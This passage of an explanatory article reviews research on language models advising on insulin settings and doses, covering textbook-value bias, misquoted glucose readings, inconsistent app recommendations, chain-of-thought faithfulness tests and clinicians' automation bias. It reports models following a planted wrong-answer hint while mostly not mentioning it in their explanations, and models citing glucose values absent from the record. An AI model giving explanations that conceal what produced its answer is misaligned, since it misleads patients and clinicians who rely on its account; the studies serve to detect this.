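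Some of that gap may reflect different definitions, because a system that accounts for the long tail of insulin action needs a longer duration setting than a straight-line calculator, and the models had no information about which system each person used. Entering the wrong value would still affect dosing. Four hours after a 4 U dose, a straight-line estimate leaves 2.2 U on board with a nine-hour setting and none with a four-hour one, so a pump using the shorter setting could recommend 2.2 U more. For this setting, the models' bias towards the textbook value favoured too much insulin in all three people.

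### What happened when the models knew the settings

In 600 further calls, Street told the models which system the person used and what the current settings were. The recommended duration of insulin action moved to nine or ten hours. Between 58% and 98% of the recommended carbohydrate ratios were within 10% of the person's own ratio, compared with almost none before. Correction factors also improved, though less consistently.

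The models had not become better at reading the data. Two of the three people did not record their meals, so no one could calculate a carbohydrate ratio from their data. Without the settings, Sonnet wrote that the ratio "cannot be meaningfully calculated from this dataset", then recommended one anyway. With the settings, it wrote that it had stayed close to the current values because there were no meal records. Street calls this anchor substitution, meaning that the model replaced a textbook number with the number in the prompt.

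This makes the advice safer when a person's settings are already right, but useless for checking whether they are. Someone whose carbohydrate ratio is too strong, and who asks because of frequent lows after meals, may get the same ratio back. Street did not test that case. Giving the models deliberately wrong settings would show how often they detect the error.

Background insulin was different, because overnight glucose shows fairly directly whether the background rate is too high or too low. The models relied on the data most for this setting, and telling them the current rates made some of their recommendations worse. A model given a person's settings can therefore use them in place of information it would otherwise have relied on.

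### The glucose values that models quoted

The models supported their recommendations with specific readings, such as a fall from 110 to 85 mg/dL at 16:34. Street checked every quoted value against the sensor record. No model quoted more than two thirds of its values correctly, and up to 70% did not match. Giving the models the person's settings made essentially no difference. GPT-5.4 never cited a time that was missing from the record, but some of the readings it gave for those times were wrong.

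Most of the wrong values appeared somewhere in the week's data, and Street concludes that the models mixed up times instead of inventing numbers. The evidence does not establish this. A week of readings taken every five minutes contains about 2,000 values, nearly all whole numbers within a range of a few hundred, so an invented reading of 110 mg/dL would almost certainly match one of them. Either way, the wrong values did not support the recommendations they accompanied.

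### The size and position of the test

Three people are too few to show how often this happens, and all three used open-source systems that enthusiasts install themselves. Their own settings are also an imperfect standard, because an automated pump can compensate for a poor setting, and different combinations of background insulin and correction factor can give similar control. A recommendation that differed from a person's settings was therefore not necessarily wrong, but this hardly justifies recommending a correction factor of 50 both to someone who uses 45 and to someone who uses 130.

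Street discloses developing one of the pump systems involved and using Anthropic's Claude Code to analyse the results and draft the manuscript. Two of the five models tested were also Anthropic's, though the test had no funding from AI companies. Street had already written the *DTN UK statement on large language models* in January 2026 for a British network of diabetes technology specialists. The statement warns against relying on AI for urgent medical decisions such as insulin adjustments.

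The article draws on a preprint. Street registered six predictions before looking at the results, and the data confirmed one and partly confirmed two. The pull towards textbook values was not among the six. Street noticed it afterwards, and a larger test still has to confirm it. After testing a paid settings-review app later in the year, Street concluded that developers should not offer AI-generated settings at all.

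### Why the same average harms people unequally

Suppose a model recommends a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit to everyone. Four people each have a glucose reading of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120, with no insulin on board and no food still to absorb. The dose at a factor of 50 is always 2.0 U, but its effect depends on each person's true factor:

| True correction factor (mg/dL per unit) | Total daily insulin by the 1800 rule | Correct dose | Where 2.0 U takes glucose (mg/dL) |
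|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 14 U | 0.77 U | Below zero on paper |
| 100 | 18 U | 1.00 U | 20 |
| 45 | 40 U | 2.22 U | 130 |
| 25 | 72 U | 4.00 U | 170 |

Glucose cannot fall below zero, so the result in the top row means the person would have severe hypoglycaemia long before the insulin finished acting. The person with a factor of 45 gets slightly too little insulin and ends 10 mg/dL above target, which hardly matters.

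A short formula explains the imbalance. If the reading is *D* above target, then once the dose has acted

distance from target = *D* × (1 − true factor ÷ assumed factor)

If the true factor is lower than the assumed one, the result is positive but never larger than *D*, because too small a correction at worst leaves glucose where it started. If the true factor is higher, the result is negative and has no lower limit. For example, when *D* is 100 mg/dL, the true factor is 130 and the assumed factor is 50, the result is 100 × (1 − 2.6) = −160, or 160 mg/dL below target. Errors that cancel out across a group of patients can therefore still do more harm than good.

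At meals, using an average carbohydrate ratio causes a larger dose error for people who need a lot of insulin. For 60 grams of carbohydrate, an average ratio of 12.5 grams per unit gives 4.8 U. Someone whose true ratio is 7.5 needs 8.0 U, and at a correction factor of 45 mg/dL per unit, the missing 3.2 U would leave their glucose about 144 mg/dL too high. Someone whose true ratio is 25 needs only 2.4 U and would get double that.

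People who use little insulin are most at risk, including young children, many slim adults, and people whose own pancreas still produces some. By the 1800 rule, the nine-year-old in the Oxford study would get about twice the right correction dose. On an automated pump, the wrong correction factor would also keep affecting corrections through the night.

The results seem to contradict Street, who advises special caution with a correction factor below 50 or a carbohydrate ratio below 10 and describes recommendations for people with factors of 80 to 120 as roughly right. A model that recommends a factor of 50 to a person whose factor is 100 doubles every correction dose, while people with factors below 50 would mostly get too little insulin.

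Clinics also start from textbook formulas, but they apply them to the patient's own insulin use. *Long-term efficacy and safety of sensor-augmented pump for type 1 diabetes* describes a clinic that divides 1700 by total daily insulin to get the first correction factor, and 450 by the same total to get the carbohydrate ratio. This gives a factor of 121 and a ratio of 32 for someone who uses 14 U a day, and a factor of 43 and a ratio of 11 for someone who uses 40 U. The clinic starts people on about 80% of their previous daily insulin when they move to a pump, then adjusts the settings to their glucose readings. A model that did the same calculations would give these two people different advice even without using their glucose readings.

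### Errors in counting carbohydrate

Overestimating the carbohydrate in a meal also leads to too much insulin. Models overestimate it in some tests and underestimate it in others. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026) gave four models written descriptions of 124 meals, with the weight of each food, in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*. They collected the answers in late 2025 and compared them with a joint calculation by three clinicians.

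All four models slightly underestimated carbohydrate on average, by 0.3 grams for ChatGPT-5.0 and up to 2.6 grams for Claude 4 Sonnet. At 10 grams per unit of insulin, the average shortfall was less than 0.3 U per meal, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Errors were larger in meals with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 were each off by more than 10 grams in 29.2% of these meals, mostly because they underestimated. Claude was off by that much in 45.8% and also produced the most large overdoses.

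The models' estimates also varied less than the clinicians', with standard deviations of 16.3 to 19.0 grams compared with 19.6. Underestimating the largest meals would reduce the spread, similar to the pull towards typical values in the pump test, but a handful of large mistakes could also explain it.

Models erred in the opposite direction when estimating carbohydrate from photographs. In Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* (April 2026), Street sent each of 13 food photographs to each of four models more than 500 times. All four overestimated carbohydrate on average. On the five meals with the most reliable reference values, GPT-5.4's estimates would have added an average of 1.2 units of insulin per meal, at one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate.

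That average depends heavily on individual meals. GPT-5.4 estimated that a cheese sandwich with 40 grams of carbohydrate had about 74 grams, which would lead to an overdose of 3.4 U. If the sandwich was one of the five meals and each counted equally, it accounts for about 0.7 U of the 1.2 U average. The other three models estimated about 28 grams for the same sandwich, which would lead to a dose 1.2 U too low. With so few photographs, the test is better evidence that the errors can be large than that they always favour too much insulin.

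### How models weigh mild lows against mild highs

Even someone who knows exactly how a person responds to insulin has to decide how much risk of low glucose to accept in return for fewer highs. To study how models make that trade-off, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, showed five commercial models pairs of glucose summaries from simulated people with type 1 diabetes and asked which person had better control. They used the choices to rank every summary, then compared the rankings with time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index, which reflects the judgement of diabetes clinicians.

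The index adds up the percentages of time that a person spends outside the range, with a different weight for each level:

risk index = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

"Very low" means below 54 mg/dL and "very high" means above 250. A percentage point of time spent mildly low counts three times as much toward the score as a point spent mildly high. A person who spends 4% of the time mildly low and 10% mildly high scores 17.6, and so does a person who spends 1% mildly low and 19% mildly high. The first is in range 86% of the time and the second 80%, so someone who judged by time in range would prefer the first person's treatment and accept the extra lows.

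The newer models agreed with the clinicians' index more closely than older ones did. But when Chandak and colleagues made small changes to the summaries, some models weighted mild lows and mild highs differently from the index, despite high agreement overall. A model that gives mild lows less weight than the index does might favour more insulin, while giving mild highs less weight might have the opposite effect. The models only compared summaries, so it is still unknown whether these differences affect the doses they recommend.

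## Is a model's written reasoning evidence that its dose is right?

Most people who ask a chatbot about insulin cannot check the dose directly, so they may judge it by the explanation that comes with it. An explanation can be good in three ways. Its reasoning is coherent if the steps fit together and lead to the answer, correct if it gets the relevant facts, the arithmetic and the dose right, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Reasoning can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

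Take the stacking example again, where glucose is 220 mg/dL and the right correction is only 0.5 U because 1.5 U from an earlier dose is still active. Three imaginary models answer as follows:

| What the model writes | What actually produced the dose | The reasoning is |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose is 100 above target and one unit lowers it by 50, so take 2 U | The model gives 2 U for almost any high reading | Coherent only |
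| Take 0.5 U. Insulin lasts four hours. The target is 120 | The model copied 0.5 U from a nurse's advice earlier in the chat | Correct only |
| 1.5 U is still active, so add it to avoid stacking: 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 U | That addition | Faithful only |

The 3.5 U dose would be the most harmful, because together with the active insulin it would lower glucose by 250 mg/dL. But a careful reader would probably notice the error, since adding active insulin to a dose makes stacking worse. The error in the 2 U answer is more likely to go unnoticed, because its facts and arithmetic are correct and its only fault is an omission.

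A reader can judge coherence from the text alone, and correctness by comparing the text with the glucose record and the person's settings. The text rarely shows whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning whether it actually produced the dose. The Oxford study includes an unusual case in which the model calculated over 130 but answered 5 U/h, so the text itself shows that the calculation did not produce the dose. Usually, researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something, running the model again and comparing the results.

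### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran such tests on 14 models using multiple-choice medical questions. Most of the models were small or dated from 2024 or earlier, and the newest was Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. In one test, the researchers changed an important detail in the question, such as the patient's age or the severity of an illness, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. For example, one question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

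For the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of these edits affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither thought the edit had clearly made a different option correct. But the reasoning often described a patient or illness that was no longer in the question.

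In another test, the researchers deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and had each model continue from the damaged text. Accuracy barely changed, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original scores. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that the final answer does not depend on it. They consider this a weaker criticism than "unfaithful", because decorative reasoning does not necessarily misdescribe how the model reached its answer and may still help a reader check that answer.

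In the damaged-text test, the models may have solved the problem again rather than ignored their own reasoning, since they could still see the original question. Either would produce the same score. Exam questions also rely heavily on recall, while each step of an insulin calculation uses the result of the one before. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), a paper on language models in general, cites evidence that extra reasoning usually helps with arithmetic and logic but does little for simple factual questions. Written steps may therefore affect a calculated insulin dose more than they affect the choice of a drug in an exam. But the calculation may still start from a correction factor that the model recalled, and clear arithmetic does not explain why it chose that factor.

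*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three more capable models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 exam questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

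That figure is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could reach it without one of them. Insulin calculations have less redundancy. Without the time of the last dose, nothing in the stacking example justifies 0.5 U rather than 1 U or 1.5 U. Deleting that time from an insulin question would be a better test, because a model that still answered 0.5 U would have based the dose on something other than the calculation it wrote.

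The hint test by Afolabi and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They added a line to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint caused most of these answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but usually followed it anyway.

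Someone who writes "my brother thinks I need 4 U, is that right?" could similarly get a medical-sounding argument for 4 U that is based on the brother's opinion. The study did not test this, and a relative's guess is a weaker prompt than a line that states the correct answer. It is still safer to ask the model for a dose before suggesting one.

A clinician's approval can't establish faithfulness either. *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2025 workshop presentation, reports "clinician-verified" explanations and quotes a clinician's praise for the controller. This supports the claim that the explanations are clear and clinically useful. To show that they are faithful, the researchers would also have to change an input that an explanation cites, such as a recent meal, and check whether the dose changes as the explanation implies.

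### The right figures, but different conclusions

A model can also quote a person's data accurately and still reach an unreliable conclusion. Diabettech's *The world’s first digital endocrinologist, and why you should keep your money* describes Tim Street's August 2026 test of a paid Android app that used chatbots to review insulin pump settings. The app put a person's glucose and pump data into a structured file and supplied four prompts to use with any chatbot. The user pasted the final answer back into the app, which checked it and showed whether to keep or change each of 23 settings.

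Street used a 14-day record of his own data. Glucose was in range 86% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 5% of the time, with a cluster of lows in the hour after midnight. He ran the app's prompts 490 times across eleven models, up to fifty times per model, starting a new conversation for each run.

Between 96.8% and 100% of the figures the models quoted were in the record, a large improvement on Street's April test of pump settings. Eight of the eleven models supported nearly every change with a figure from the record. Llama 4 Maverick was the clear exception, giving no figure for 53 of its 56 changes.

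Their recommendations were much less consistent. Two of the settings were safety limits: the maximum insulin on board that the pump's automation may build up and the maximum background rate.

| Model | Recommendations across repeated conversations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Lowered the insulin-on-board limit in 49 of 50, with 18 different pairs of safety limits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 different pairs of safety limits |
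| Claude Opus 5 | 5 different pairs of safety limits |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 | Left the safety limits alone every time |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Changed the correction factor in 20 of 48, to 14 different values |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Raised the midnight background rate in 16 and lowered it in 7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash most often proposed an insulin-on-board limit of 7 U, but it also proposed 4 U and 15 U. DeepSeek's correction factors ranged from 30 to 180 mg/dL per unit, while Street's current factor is 56. If 56 is right, a manual correction meant to lower glucose from 220 to 120 mg/dL would bring it to 33 with a factor of 30 and to 189 with a factor of 180. The file also contained sensitivity values of 38 to 124 that the pump system had calculated automatically, and Street thinks DeepSeek may have confused these with the profile setting.

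The same model could also give different advice based on the same figure. Gemini 3.6 Flash repeatedly cited that 18.5% of readings at 1 am were below 70 mg/dL. In about four out of five conversations, it recommended raising the overnight glucose targets. In the others, it left the targets alone and recommended cutting the midnight background rate. Both changes reduce insulin overnight, but cutting the background rate implies that the rate itself is too high. Street thought the lows came from evening insulin that was still acting after midnight.

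Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 blamed the earlier insulin and left the night settings alone in all but one of their conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro also blamed the earlier insulin in 40 of 50 conversations and named insulin stacking as the problem, but it raised the overnight target as a safety margin. The higher target might have prevented some lows, but it did not address the cause the model had identified. Llama 4 Maverick changed the background rate in 18 conversations, and its only explanation, "No strong evidence to change", was a reason to leave the rate alone.

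*PsychBench* (2025), a test of models on psychiatric records, found a similar gap between diagnosis and advice. When asked to reason step by step, the models accurately summarised which drugs a patient had taken and how well each had worked, but then tended to recommend drugs that had worked poorly.

Quoting the app's file accurately also did not protect the models from a fault in it. The file gave a daily insulin total of about 20 U, which left out background insulin. Street's true total was nearer 36 U. In 49 of 50 conversations, Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 20 U as the whole day's insulin, and in 48 it cut the safety limits partly for that reason. Opus 5 added the background insulin back in all eleven of its conversations that passed the app's check. Claude Haiku 4.5 pointed out the omission in 19 of 20. By the 1800 rule, 20 U a day implies a correction factor of 90 mg/dL per unit, while 36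 U a day implies 50. A model that used the file's total could therefore wrongly conclude that Street's factor of 56 was much too strong.

The app caught none of this because it checked only the form of the answer. It required all 23 settings to be present, the current values to match the file and the main recommendation to use one of five permitted words. A correction factor of 180 passed as easily as one of 56, yet the app rejected nine of Opus 5's twenty answers for formatting errors, usually a single missing bracket. Street worked out these rules by pasting 25 chatbot answers into the app and watching what it accepted.

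Models choose their words partly at random, so the reasoning in each conversation may have been faithful, and led to the limits that followed, even though the limits varied. But the evidence the models cited did not determine those limits. A total of 20 U a day might be a reason to lower an insulin-on-board limit of 25 U, but it doesn't explain why the new limit should be 7 U rather than 4 U or 15 U. A user who ran the prompts once would see one of these numbers with a sensible argument for it, and couldn't tell that the next conversation might give another.

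*User Beware*, a 2026 case series on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment, found that models recommended different doses when a user repeated the same prompt. The recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for the most consistent model and 469% for ChatGPT, although most of the models backed their answers with equations.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily right either. In Street's food photograph test, one model estimated the carbohydrate in the same sandwich 510 times. Its estimates stayed very close to 28 grams, but the sandwich contained 40 grams.

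The app test covers one person over two weeks, and nobody changed Street's settings to test his explanation of the lows. Diabettech acknowledges that one record is weaker evidence than it seems. Street has submitted the study for peer review and posted it as a preprint. After he published his findings, the developer withdrew the app and refunded subscribers.

### When does reasoning make answers less accurate?

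Asking a model for reasoning can also change its answer, sometimes for the worse. The largest comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real medical text, such as diagnosing a condition or extracting details from a record. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first. The step-by-step instruction lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points. Weaker models generally lost more. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

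The drop was larger on items where a model wrote more. Numbers and units were unusually common in the reasoning behind wrong answers. This matters for insulin, but it doesn't show that numbers caused the errors. Tasks with many measurements may be harder, and none of the tasks involved choosing an insulin dose. Llama 3.3 70B lost 3 points here, while the Llama 3 models in the Oxford study generally controlled glucose better with chain of thought. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

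*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compares answers from MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, with and without step-by-step reasoning on 4,183 exam questions. Reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Selecting whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable, without having it write anything, gave 51.8% accuracy, so some of the medical information in the model did not reach its written answers.

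The test limited each response to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning before it reached an answer. The researchers counted any response without a readable answer as wrong, so the limit may explain part of the drop.

The picture is better for models that learned to reason during training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. Wu and colleagues tested both modes with and without the step-by-step instruction, and their appendix gives these average scores:

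| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, step by step | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, thinking mode raised the score at all six model sizes tested, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding the instruction to reason step by step lowered it again. The study's main result therefore applies to a particular kind of prompt, and its data suggest that reasoning can improve clinical answers when a model has been trained to reason.

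On open-ended questions, a newer model gained more from reasoning. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) compares thinking and non-thinking versions of a medical model based on Google's Gemma 4. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders score against written criteria, the thinking version scored 9.61 points higher. The gap was only 0.85 points before the medical training, so the benefit came from combining reasoning with that training. The training hardly changed the thinking version's scores on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that exam-style tests can miss much of the benefit.

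*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested Qwen models on medical questions that included an option not to answer. Turning on thinking slightly increased accuracy but also made the models slightly less likely to abstain. Even a small drop in abstention is unhelpful for insulin dosing, because when the time of someone's last insulin dose is missing, the right response is to ask for it before suggesting another dose.

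### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

Written reasoning helps people find errors that they couldn't see from a number alone. The model's explanation put Street's insulin use at 20 U a day, an error that someone who knows their own use could spot at once. If the app had shown him only a new limit of 7 U, he could not have seen that error.

Reviewers can also check reasoning on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for unsupported claims in the reasoning of four other models on three difficult hospital tasks. It found them in 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and in 23.1% to 27.5% of the other three models' responses. A clinical expert reviewed a sample and agreed with about 97% of o3's flags. Neither the expert nor any software could have looked for the faulty steps without the written reasoning.

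Reasoning with no visible mistake is therefore only weak evidence that a dose is right, although a visible mistake is a good reason to distrust the dose. Suppose a model suggests 100 doses, of which 80 are right, and its reasoning is convincing for 76 of the right doses and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 94 doses with convincing reasoning, 76 are right, or 81%, which is barely better than the 80% for all doses. The improvement is small because the reasoning is convincing almost as often when the dose is wrong as when it is right.

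A more specific check, such as whether the model correctly accounted for insulin on board, can help much more. If the model did so for 72 of the right doses and only 4 of the wrong ones, a reader who accepts only those 76 doses will be right 95% of the time. These figures are invented, and the true ones will depend on the model and the question. The check works only if the final dose matches the written calculation. If the model subtracts 1.5 U from 2 U in its reasoning but then recommends 2 U, the subtraction doesn't support that dose.

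## Do patients and clinicians notice the errors?

Being able to read a model's reasoning protects people from its mistakes only if they notice them. Researchers have tested how lay people and doctors respond to wrong medical advice, mostly about diagnoses and general health questions. None of the studies described here asked anyone to judge a wrong insulin dose, so they are only indirect evidence about insulin errors.

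### Lay readers and inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option, and 44% of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

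In one of three experiments, 96 lay readers rated a random selection of answers without knowing who had written them:

| Lay readers' rating | Accurate GPT-3 answers | Low-accuracy GPT-3 answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

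Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, readers guessed whether a doctor or a model had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

The "low accuracy" group included any answer that one physician called accurate and three marked "maybe", so some answers in it may have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong. The readers were also imagining themselves as patients. Someone with years of experience using insulin might be harder to convince than they were, and a frightened parent might be easier to convince.

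Lay readers also tend to like newer models' answers about diabetes. *DiaGuide-LLM* (Lundervold, 2025) reports 1,810 ratings of knowledge, helpfulness and empathy. GPT-4o scored higher than health professionals in 46.7% of evaluations and lower in 23.3%, though the differences were small. Participants with less education rated GPT-4o higher for knowledge, but nobody checked whether its answers were correct.

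### Specialists rating advice about glucose data

Diabetes specialists preferred a model's answers too. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) combined real CGM records with invented patient descriptions to make 12 cases. Six senior UK clinicians answered 144 patient questions about these cases, and so did a system based on GPT-5.1. Three of the clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers without being told its source, for a total of 864 ratings. Nobody rated their own answers.

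The last column gives the agreement between individual raters, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement about which answers were better:

| Quality (1–5) | Model | Clinicians | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 0.32 |
| Actionability (clear next steps) | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.32 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.22 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.21 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.09 |
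| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.27 |

The model's lead was largest for empathy and actionability. Raters flagged major safety concerns equally often for the model and the clinicians, in 3 of 432 ratings each (0.7%). Minor concerns were also about equally common, at 9.3% and 9.7%.

These results do not show that models are safe for dosing. Ordinary code had already calculated the average glucose, time in range and other measures, so the model had no chance to miscalculate them. The researchers had also instructed it not to prescribe treatment, so it had few chances to recommend a dangerous dose. Guo and colleagues say that the study does not establish that the system is suitable for adjusting medication.

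The study is also a weak test of whether specialists notice errors. The researchers did not plant any mistakes, so nobody knows how many the raters missed. Agreement on clinical accuracy was 0.09, which means that about nine-tenths of the variation in scores came from differences between raters and chance, not from differences between answers. This may partly be because most answers scored 4 or 5, which left little variation for raters to agree on. Even so, one specialist's accuracy score did little to predict another's for the same answer.

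Although the study hid the source of each answer, raters correctly identified whether a clinician or the model had written it in 81% of ratings. An earlier version of the paper was called *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, but the journal version replaced "blinded" with "source-masked". One of the raters had also helped refine the questions and the model's instructions.

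### Doctors given wrong advice

Planting errors is a more direct test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions if they wished.

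Half the physicians saw error-free suggestions and scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases where neither saw errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

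Readers could have detected some of the errors from the text alone. In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes a patient whose symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A reader could have caught that by comparing the advice with the case notes. But many models left out insulin on board when advising caregivers, and an omission like that gives the reader no false statement to find.

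The trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of the good advice. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI system.

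Doctors can also miss that something is wrong. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues report that 141 of 190 physicians who made harmful decisions while using a deliberately misleading model noticed nothing unusual about it.

Model advice can still improve decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then see a model's answer with its sources and decide whether to change their own. The model was a version of Llama 4 that searched medical texts. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

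When physicians had the right answer and the model had the wrong one, they were much more likely to keep their own if they judged that none of the sources supported the model. They did so in 23 of 25 such cases, compared with 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one source supported it. The researchers did not assign good or bad sources at random, so some physicians may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result suggests that physicians can reject wrong advice when they check the evidence and find it lacking, but are much more vulnerable to it when the evidence seems to fit.

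### Is fluency the cause?

People can trust wrong advice even when it comes without fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product, but no written argument. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

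Fluency may still make overtrust worse, but the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly. Another review, *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, attributes warnings that fluent output encourages premature acceptance to opinion and survey papers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* uses the phrase "fluency trap" in its summary of the Pakistan trial. But the trial varied whether the advice was correct, not how well it was written, so it can't show that fluency caused the harm.

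Several other features could make an answer more convincing, and the studies separate them only partly:

- **Length.** In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the doctors' and GPT-3's answers did not differ significantly in length, so length is unlikely to explain why readers preferred GPT-3. Guo and colleagues' model wrote 211 words on average and the clinicians only 73. Statistical adjustment suggested that length did not explain the model's higher scores, but one clinician averaged 191 words and the other five about 49. Any comparison at similar lengths therefore depends heavily on one person's writing.
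- **Authority.** In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, readers saw a random label that attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. Attributing an accurate GPT-3 answer to a doctor made readers trust it more, but the same label did not increase trust in the low-accuracy answers.
- **Apparent evidence.** Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a relevant-looking source can make a wrong answer much harder to reject. A glucose reading quoted from someone's own record might have the same effect, even if it doesn't support the dose.

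Lay readers said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors', which is the closest hint about fluency itself. Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly, so the readers may have been responding to organisation or tone. But the answers also differed in content, and the study cannot show that easier reading led to greater trust.

These studies support the claim that people often accept wrong advice that looks competent, but they do not show how much of that acceptance is due to fluent writing. None of them compared smooth and clumsy versions of the same answer. Researchers could do this by showing people with diabetes the wrong 2 U answer from the stacking example, written either smoothly or clumsily, with the same facts, length, stated confidence and source. If more people accepted the smooth version, the difference would be due to fluency.

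### When the person and the model miss the same thing

Readers are most useful as a check when they notice what the model missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second opinion reduces errors only if it is wrong on different cases from the first. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, that a recent paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that clinicians' and chatbots' reasoning errors add up instead of cancelling out.

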